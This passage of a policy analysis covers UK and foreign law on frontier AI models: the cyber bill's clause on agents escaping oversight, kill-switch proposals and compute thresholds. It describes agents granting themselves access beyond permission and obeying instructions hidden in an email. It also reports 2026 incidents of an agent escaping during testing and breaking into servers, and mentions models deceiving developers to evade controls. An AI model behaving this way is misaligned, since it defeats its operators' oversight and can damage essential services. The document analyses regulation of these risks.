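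Releasing a model might be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits supplying a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. The maximum sentence is two years. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, the company also commits the offence if a senior manager does so while acting within their authority. If, for example, the head of security warned by email that criminals would use the model, and the chief executive replied approving the launch anyway, those emails could be important evidence.

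Without such an email, prosecutors would struggle, because the model has many lawful uses and the company never investigated the unlawful ones. The offence depends on what the supplier believed, so a company that avoids testing may be safer from prosecution than one that tests and finds a problem.

If criminals use the model to steal patient records from a hospital, the police can pursue them. The ICO can investigate whether the hospital protected the records with appropriate security, as it was required to do, and the regulators under the NIS regime, the UK's cyber security rules for essential services, can examine its defences. None of these powers allows a regulator to penalise the developer for releasing the model untested.

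The hospital could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, although the two had no dealings with each other, and that testing would probably have prevented the theft. English courts are also reluctant to hold one party responsible for a crime that somebody else chose to commit.

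## New and proposed UK powers over frontier models

The UK is close to giving ministers their first power aimed specifically at AI agents. In October 2026, the government amended the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add a clause on agents that escape human oversight or control. The clause would impose no new duties until ministers made regulations, and the bill was still before Parliament on 6 December. In 2024, Labour promised a broader law on the most capable models, but it has never reached Parliament, and the business secretary has now rejected the idea.

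### What the cyber bill changes

The bill updates the NIS regime, which requires operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the version introduced on 12 November 2025, eleven months before the government proposed the AI clause.

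That version was mainly about the other companies that essential services depend on. In a Lords debate in July 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government said the regime would cover data centres above certain thresholds, companies that manage large flows of electricity to and from smart appliances, and large and medium managed service providers. Managed service providers give customers ongoing help, such as remote IT support, and the government wants to regulate them because they have deep access to their customers' systems. An AI agent that can read a company's files and change its settings raises the same concern.

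The bill would also speed up incident reporting. A regulated organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The reports would go to both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. Organisations would have to report significant incidents that compromise a system's security even if the service keeps running.

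The regime covers companies based on the service they provide, whatever technology they use. An electricity network operator that uses an AI agent to run part of its control room is already responsible for the risk the agent poses to its systems, as it is for any other software. But the operator may know little about how the agent's underlying model behaves, and the regime does not require the model's developer to tell it.

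### The clause on AI agents

On 12 October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government hoped to add measures to get organisations to identify and report near misses, reduce the risks that AI creates across organisations, and investigate AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described loss of control as a situation "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The government tabled its amendment a week later, and the House of Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

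The clause lets ministers make regulations about the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, Smith (2026) writes that the government could use it to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, make developers test their own models and penalise those that refuse. Narayan's aims are more modest and mostly concern learning from incidents. The two accounts are compatible because a power can be much wider than the current minister's plans for it, and a later minister could use more of it.

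The regulations would apply to "regulated persons", generally the organisations in the NIS regime: operators of essential services, certain providers of digital and managed services, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. A developer outside those groups would have no duties under the regulations, however capable its model.

Under the bill as introduced, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the NIS rules is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the same limit applied to the AI regulations, a developer with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million. Smith objects that politicians could impose the sanctions. Under the NIS regime, the sector's regulator normally imposes them, although in some sectors, such as health in England, the regulator is a government department.

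The clause leaves important definitions to ministers, and the definitions will determine how much it covers. Suppose a water company gives an AI agent permission to order chemicals. The agent might:

- give itself access to the pump controls, because this helps it finish a task;
- follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a supplier's email;
- carry out a badly worded order exactly and empty a storage tank.

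In the first case, the company has clearly lost control of the agent. In the second, someone else has taken control of it, and in the third, the agent has done what it was told. A broad definition of losing "oversight or control" could cover all three cases, while a narrow one might cover only the first. Even a broad definition would probably not help the hospital in the previous section, because the criminals who stole its patient records were in full control of the model they used.

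Near misses are also hard to define. Agents often try to open files they have no permission to read, and the computer blocks them. If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, a large company could have thousands to report each week, and the serious ones would be hard to find. But a definition that required actual damage would exclude the warnings the government most wants.

The government has some reason to leave these questions until later. The House of Lords Library notes that it is very uncertain how likely such incidents are, when they might happen and what form they would take. Regulations are also easier to revise than an Act. But the delay means Parliament is being asked to approve a power without knowing what counts as losing control of an agent.

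Ministers must consult before making the regulations, and Parliament must approve them. The government's October package also included a limit on sharing information abroad. Telecompaper reported that only partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, could receive the information.

### The bill's progress through Parliament

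The bill was not yet law on 6 December 2026. MPs examined it line by line in committee in February. The King's Speech of 13 May confirmed that the bill would carry over into the new session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made its own changes, which the Lords was due to consider on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before the bill can become an Act.

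The government tabled the AI clause so late that Smith complained 26 October was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise it in either House. MPs did have another opportunity on 24 November, but the Commons committee had finished its work eight months before the clause existed, so MPs never examined its wording as closely as the rest of the bill. The consultation on the regulations will therefore matter more than usual.

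### Would the clause reach a foreign developer?

Smith argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer is based. The government says the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI. The test for critical suppliers determines whether both can be right.

Under the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company as a critical supplier if:

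- the company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees;
- it relies on computer systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential service;
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in the UK.

A small company can meet this test. Narayan told MPs in February that size is an imperfect guide to risk, and that the provisions on critical suppliers allow the regime to cover smaller providers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

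If a British electricity network wants to use a model made by a Californian developer, the developer's legal position depends on how the network obtains and uses the model.

| How the network uses the model | Could the developer be a critical supplier? |
|---|---|
| It buys access from the developer for an agent that helps balance the grid | Yes, if a failure could cause serious power cuts |
| It buys access from the developer to draft letters to customers | Probably not, because the power would stay on |
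| It buys a grid-control tool from a software firm that uses the model | Probably not, because the software firm is the direct supplier |
| It downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers | Probably not, because a fault at the developer would not affect the network |

Smith is therefore right about the first arrangement, although the developer would have no duties until a regulator designated it. She goes too far when she suggests the same applies to a company that builds on an open-weight model. Once the network has its own copy, the developer's systems could go offline for a month without affecting the grid. The model could still do a lot of damage, but of the two companies, only the network would have duties.

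The third arrangement shows a weakness in the test. Many businesses, like the furniture shop in the first section, buy AI tools from software firms and never deal with a developer. A regulator could designate the software firm, but that firm may be unable to examine or change the model. The developer could do both, but it is one step too far from the network to meet the test.

AI developers may also fall within the regime as providers of "relevant digital services", which it already covers. These are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition. This was a probing amendment to find out whether the definition already includes language models and chatbots. The current definition names neither, but a chatbot that searches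 the web resembles a search engine, and a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers could arguably be providing cloud computing. If either counts as a relevant digital service, a large developer could be covered without any regulator designating it.

The government is right that the bill is not a general framework for AI, because a developer outside the regulated groups would have no duties under the clause. But the clause could still have effects beyond those groups. If the regulations required a developer to test its model before an electricity network used it to balance the grid, the developer would be testing the same model that millions of other customers use, and would probably correct any serious flaw for all of them.

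How far this goes depends on whom ministers choose to regulate. They could put all the duties on the electricity network, which would have to monitor its agents, limit their permissions and report problems. That would fit the government's description of the clause, and enforcement would be easier because the network is in the UK. However, the network could report only what it saw. If an agent changed settings it should not have, the network would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of noticing and a full report within 72 hours. By then it could describe the damage, but probably could not explain why the model had behaved as it did. Probably only the developer would know whether the same thing had happened to other customers.

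### The bill that Labour promised

The cyber bill gives ministers a power over AI in essential services, whereas Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government repeated that aim in the King's Speech that month, saying it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but did not name a bill.

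In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come in 2025. It would turn companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make AISI more independent of ministers. The plan was narrow, since the companies had already accepted the main obligation in principle and a short bill could have covered it.

No such bill appeared. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. By June, ministers were planning a more comprehensive bill for the next session of Parliament, which would also deal with copyright. This made legislating much harder, because safety rules for a handful of models now depended on settling whether companies should need permission to train on protected works, an issue on which musicians, publishers and developers strongly disagreed.

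The King's Speech that opened the next parliamentary session on 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with some image generators and chatbots, but the promise to regulate the most powerful models covered neither.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The most detailed case for a statute now comes from *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026. The committee is chaired by a Labour MP, Liam Byrne, and Labour has seven of its eleven seats. The report concludes that the UK leads the world in AI security research but has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier models. It argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to unreleased models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe.

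The committee found ten gaps. The cyber bill would help with some of them, mainly where an essential service is involved.

| Gap identified by the committee | What the cyber bill could add |
|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | Nothing general; regulations could define loss of control |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Possibly access to models from regulated companies |
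| No independent verification of safety claims | Possibly inspection of regulated companies |
| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Little, unless the developer is itself regulated |
| No proof of safety before release | Possibly testing before an essential service uses a model |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Reporting by regulated companies, perhaps including near misses |
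| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A power to direct regulated companies on national security grounds |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

The bill as introduced gave ministers the power to direct companies. They could use it to order the electricity network to disconnect an AI agent if national security required it, but not to stop an unregulated developer from releasing the model behind the agent.

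The most serious omissions are internal controls and safeguards against irreversible release. The incidents of summer 2026 showed that an agent can escape while its developer is testing it, before any essential service has bought it. The cyber bill would do little about such a test unless the regime already covered the developer. Nobody can recall published weights, so safeguards against irreversible release have to apply before publication. The committee is particularly concerned about open-weight models from China because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control.

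To close the gaps, the committee suggests that five approaches may be necessary:

- targeted laws and regulations to deal with known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights that gives people protections and remedies;
- criminal offences for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm would change the law most. It would make developers responsible for finding out what damage their models might do, and could cover risks nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the law. British health and safety law similarly requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators and courts decide over time what that means.

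A duty of this kind would be vague at first. Under the four-part test in the first section, it would identify who owes it but not exactly what they have to do. A developer could reasonably ask how to prevent harm from a model that strangers can use for almost anything. The targeted rules would supply some of the detail, for example by requiring particular tests or reports.

The other three approaches are criminal offences, digital rights and a convention between countries. Criminal offences deter people from misusing a model, but they have little effect on an attacker the police cannot reach and none on an AI agent that acts by itself. Digital rights help people after something has gone wrong. A convention could bind the countries where the leading developers are based, but only if those countries joined it. The committee says that each approach has limits on its own and asks the government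 for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

The committee proposes a regulator to enforce the new duties, because AISI is not one. Amendments to the cyber bill from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, published by UK Parliament, instead refer to a new clause that would give AISI itself powers over standards, inspection and enforcement. AISI's staff already know how to test advanced models, but developers might be more guarded with a body that could penalise them.

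The committee presents regulation as a condition for economic growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise UK labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and calculates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that the UK will get these benefits only if people and businesses trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The argument is plausible, but the figures do not show how much of the growth depends on a new law, so they are weak evidence for any particular rule.

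The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it could not easily control how a company in San Francisco trains one. This is partly why the committee also wants an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

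Governments normally reply to select committee reports within two months, so a formal response should come by mid-January 2027.

### Emergency powers and a ban on certain capabilities

Some parliamentarians want a power, often called a kill switch, to shut down a dangerous AI system in an emergency. Peers urged the government to introduce one, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, September 2026). One version is in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would allow ministers to get "last-resort" powers in AI emergencies. The amendment also provides for reports on the possible causes of such emergencies, including hostile states' use of AI, cyberattacks by autonomous systems, and systems that escape human oversight.

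A kill switch would fill the gap the committee identified on halting deployment, without requiring ministers to agree in advance on how much risk is acceptable. Its main weakness is that ministers could shut down a model only within the UK. A minister could order a data centre in Slough to cut the power to a model, but the same model might also be running in Virginia, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could restart it elsewhere. Ministers could still block British companies' access to a foreign system, which would protect those companies but also stop any service that relied on the system. This explains the objection in Kelly's headline that a country that depends on foreign AI needs alternatives as well as a kill switch.

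ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent companies from building superintelligence (AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks), has drafted a law that would intervene earlier. Its *UK ASI Security Bill* identifies "precursor skills" that a system might have before it becomes superintelligent, and would let ministers add more by regulation. Persuasion appears to be one of these skills, since the draft excludes lawful expression of opinion from the actions that a system might persuade people to take.

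The draft is also meant to stop developers from avoiding the rules by having an employee click "approve" at every step and then claiming that the system cannot act alone. Under the draft, a system still counts as able to do a task independently if the human's part is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the human only provides resources or follows the system's directions. For the developer's claim to hold, the employee would have to exercise meaningful control over the important steps.

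This design covers systems based on what they can do, so a small, efficient model would not be exempt just because its training used little compute. But someone would have to test for each capability, and tests can miss some. Ministers would also have wide discretion to extend the list, so Smith's objection to the cyber bill's clause could apply here too.

### The government's position on 6 December 2026

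Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a national law on frontier AI in a BBC interview on 6 December. According to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which he considered counter-productive. He gave three main reasons:

- the UK could lose access to the most advanced models;
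- no single country could pass such a law on its own;
- competition between the United States and China drives much of AI development, and rules are of little use if there is nobody to regulate.

The first reason is a prediction about how companies would react, and the evidence on it comes from places that already have such laws. The second is wrong if taken literally, because Parliament can legislate for any company that sells a model in the UK. Reynolds presumably meant that a British law could not control the development of frontier models worldwide. That is true, but it is a better argument against a law meant to slow development everywhere than against one that requires tests before a model goes on sale in Britain. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

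The third reason is more persuasive. Britain has no developer that competes with the leading American and Chinese companies, so a British regulator would deal mainly with foreign firms that make their most important decisions and keep their most important staff and computers abroad. It could fine them or keep their products off the market, but it could not easily inspect a training run. The same problem would arise if ministers used the cyber bill's clause to regulate the Californian developer, yet the government has not treated it as a reason to drop the clause.

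The government is therefore willing to use the law to protect essential services from AI agents, but wants testing before release to remain voluntary. This is consistent if the main danger comes from how organisations use a model. It is harder to defend for dangers that arise during development or as soon as a model is released, because a hospital or electricity network can do nothing about those.

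In the days before the interview, other senior figures were asking for more. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence agency MI6, called for testing models before release to become the norm. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. Neither statement necessarily contradicts Reynolds, because testing could become the norm without a law requiring it. But both make it harder to argue that the matter can wait.

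The government is also preparing for AI incidents without introducing new legislation. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the digital department are planning how to respond if an AI agent causes serious harm, and an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Under the policy Reynolds described in December, the UK would have no law on frontier models to make that advice binding.

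## How tiered rules compare across jurisdictions

California, New York and South Korea also have stricter rules for the most powerful models. Their upper tiers start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU threshold, and most have other conditions too. China applies its strictest rules to services that could influence public opinion, regardless of training compute. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in California.

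| Jurisdiction | What triggers the upper tier | Main duties | Incident deadline | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act (since August 2025) | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new frontier model; report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
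| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California, plus filings with the state | 72 hours | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (since January 2026) | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, advanced technology and a serious potential impact | Assess and reduce risks; run a system for handling incidents; send the results to the ministry | None fixed | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
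| China, generative AI measures (since August 2023) | A public service able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, algorithm filing, control of content | 4 hours for serious cyber incidents, under general rules | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | No fine of their own; suspension, or penalties under other laws |
| UK | No tier for models | None specific to models | None | None | None |

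### The American state laws

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only if the model and the company exceed separate thresholds. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers). A large frontier developer is a company with gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

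*California SB 53* (2025) targets catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California's law is clearer about internal models than the EU AI Act, because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers them.

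Under California's SB 53, a developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law sets civil penalties only for large developers, so a start-up that met the compute threshold before it had much revenue would have to publish the report but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so.

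*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This helps explain why the law leaves so much to the companies.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after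 legislators agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026.

The final text adopts California's definition of a covered model and drops the cost threshold. It still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services wide powers to make rules, so developers may face more detailed duties later. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

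On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law or a court would have to strike it down, and neither appears to have happened to these laws by early December 2026.

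### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers many uses of AI and has a separate rule for the largest systems. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold for that rule, so the government can change it without a new Act.

A system is in the Korean upper tier only if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, relies on the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Korean Act took effect, the country's science ministry said that no existing model, Korean or foreign, qualified. In the EU, high compute alone creates a presumption that a model is in the upper tier, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

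The Korean penalties are also trivial for a large developer, with a maximum fine of 30 million won. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry can fine it only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine itself will hardly deter anyone, but the duties may still influence companies that want to keep good relations with the government or with Korean customers.

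China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have applied these requirements to most public chatbots.

China's assessment is largely about what the chatbot tells people. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. China has also published a non-binding safety framework that discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

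The Chinese system is stricter than the European one in that a public chatbot normally needs to get through the official process before launch, whereas a developer in the EU can release a model on the day it delivers its report to the AI Office. However, the Interim Measures do not cover a Chinese company that keeps a very capable model for its own engineers, because it offers no service to the public.

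### One model under each regime

Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion has just trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It has never trained a larger one. In December 2026 it releases the model worldwide as a chatbot.

The model's training compute was five times the EU's threshold for the upper tier. The company should have notified the Commission, put its safeguards in place before release and, if it signed the code, assessed the four compulsory risks. A serious breach could cost it up to $300 million.

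In California, the model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model under SB 53, so the company has no duties under that law, despite its revenue. This could change if the company built the model on an earlier one, because SB 53 also counts the earlier model's compute. If that was 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new model would count as a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act would not apply in December because it would not yet be in effect. From January, the result would be the same as in California.

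In South Korea, the company has none of the extra safety duties. It must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label the model's output. Because of its size, it must also appoint a representative there.

The company needs the security assessment and the algorithm filing to offer the chatbot to the public in mainland China, and would need them even if the model had used a hundredth of the compute.

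In the UK, an AI company must follow general laws, such as those on data protection and consumer protection, but nothing requires it to check whether its model is dangerous.

If the chatbot escapes its controls and breaks into another company's servers, but nobody is hurt, the developer may have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. California's SB 53 would not require a report because the model is below the threshold.

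Even a larger model might not trigger California's reporting duty. SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Most incidents that would give early warning of a disaster could therefore go unreported.

### Rules that follow the model or the developer

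The EU's extra duties apply model by model. If the San Francisco company has one model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trained with 5 × 10²⁴, normally only the first is in the upper tier. The company's revenue affects the size of a fine, but not whether the duties apply.

Obligations under SB 53 depend on both the model and the developer. Suppose a rival with the same revenue trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP last year. The rival is a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. If the rival now releases a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, SB 53 does not require a transparency report for it, even if better training methods have made it more capable than last year's model.

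A law could avoid this gap by covering everything a large developer does. Some matters concern the whole company anyway, such as protecting whistleblowers, keeping intruders out and deciding who can approve a release. Developers would also find it harder to avoid the rules by training several smaller models instead of one big one. However, they would have extra paperwork for models that pose no unusual risk, unless the law exempted those models.

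Company size is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by one of OpenAI's founders to build extremely capable AI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue threshold would treat it as a small business. A threshold based on research and computing spending would fit such a company better, although regulators would have to stop companies from moving that spending to affiliates.

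### The White House accord

The US federal government has no law like SB 53, but it has a voluntary agreement with some of the largest companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The vice president used the occasion to defend working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

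The accord originally had no deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the White House published these on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

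The accord goes further than SB 53 because it requires signatories to hire an auditor, whatever the size of their models. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but does not make them hire any. If the San Francisco company had signed the accord, it would have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, even though its model is below the Californian threshold.

The auditors may have little effect, though. Stan points out that no date is set for them to finish their work, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no audit a year later without breaking its promise. There is also no penalty for missing a deadline, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves".

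The accord could lead to stronger obligations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If it did, the companies would already have auditors and internal standards. For now, the accord names the companies, which meets the first part of the test for a binding duty, and it meets much of the second. However, no authority has the power to check compliance, and there is no consequence for breach.

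### Whether compute picks out the right models

Anthropic provided the best recent evidence against the 10²⁶ threshold. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many "used considerably less", according to a passage from the same post that backslashN (2026) quotes in *backslashN's Shortform*. The figures include reinforcement learning, so they are close to the total counted under SB 53.

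A law can therefore name "frontier models" and still fail to cover many of the models at the frontier. The statement does not show that Anthropic is outside SB 53. A commenter on backslashN's post noted that it says only "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the smaller Claude models would still not be frontier models under the law.

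According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point but since June had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Companies often support rules that burden their rivals, so his argument is more credible because he expects this one to burden his own company more.

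The main cause of the problem is better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute it needed a year earlier. At that rate, the San Francisco company's model would match one that needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP the year before, three times the Californian threshold.

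At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. A capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when California adopted its threshold in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, which is close to the threshold McCandlish now recommends. The estimate is an average, and progress on any one ability, such as hacking, could be faster or slower. But even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within a few years.

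France and Germany want the EU threshold to go up, while Anthropic wants the American one to go down. Both positions make sense, because the right threshold depends on what the law is meant to cover. It should rise as developers build bigger models if the law is meant for the few most advanced ones, but fall if the law is meant for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since such models are getting cheaper to build. The EU defines its upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, while SB 53 is about a fixed amount of harm. On this reasoning, the case for lowering the threshold is stronger in California than in the EU.

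Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 94 times the EU threshold, so the EU presumption now covers models trained with far less compute than the largest.

Compute also doesn't measure differences in safety between models. The Carnegie Endowment cited DeepSeek's models, which were below the Californian threshold in 2025. The US government's testing centre had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

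McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, IT之家 reported. This example is less convincing. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That may have been because nobody died or was injured. If so, lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would not make similar break-ins reportable, and California would have to change the definition of an incident instead.

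In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, saying that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

### The case for keeping compute

Even so, compute has practical advantages that are hard to replace. Developers can estimate it before training starts, earlier than any capability test could produce a result, so regulators can ask for a safety framework while it can still affect the model.

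Compute is also easy to measure. Two engineers who disagree about whether a model is dangerous should still get similar figures for its compute. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold must either give up the extra compute or find a more efficient method, which is harder than rewording a description of the model.

Outsiders can't easily check compute figures. About half of the notable models in the database that Our World in Data uses have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Developers usually keep the numbers secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said the wider debate now justified publishing Anthropic's numbers, despite the disadvantage to the company. Before that statement, outsiders had been overestimating how much compute Claude models needed. A compute threshold therefore works only if a regulator can demand the records, as the AI Office can.

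*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to SB 53, considered compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with others. California combined it with revenue, which reduced the number of companies covered but did nothing to catch capable models below the compute threshold. From 2027, the law requires the state's technology department to report each year on whether the thresholds need updating. Any change would then require legislation, whereas in the EU the Commission can change the threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

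### Other possible triggers

Capability tests measure the abilities the law is meant to guard against. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the amount of compute used to train it should not matter. But tests can miss abilities, and someone has to test a model to find out whether it belongs in the tier where testing is compulsory. Developers would probably need a short, cheap screening test for every general-purpose model and a full evaluation only for those that scored highly.

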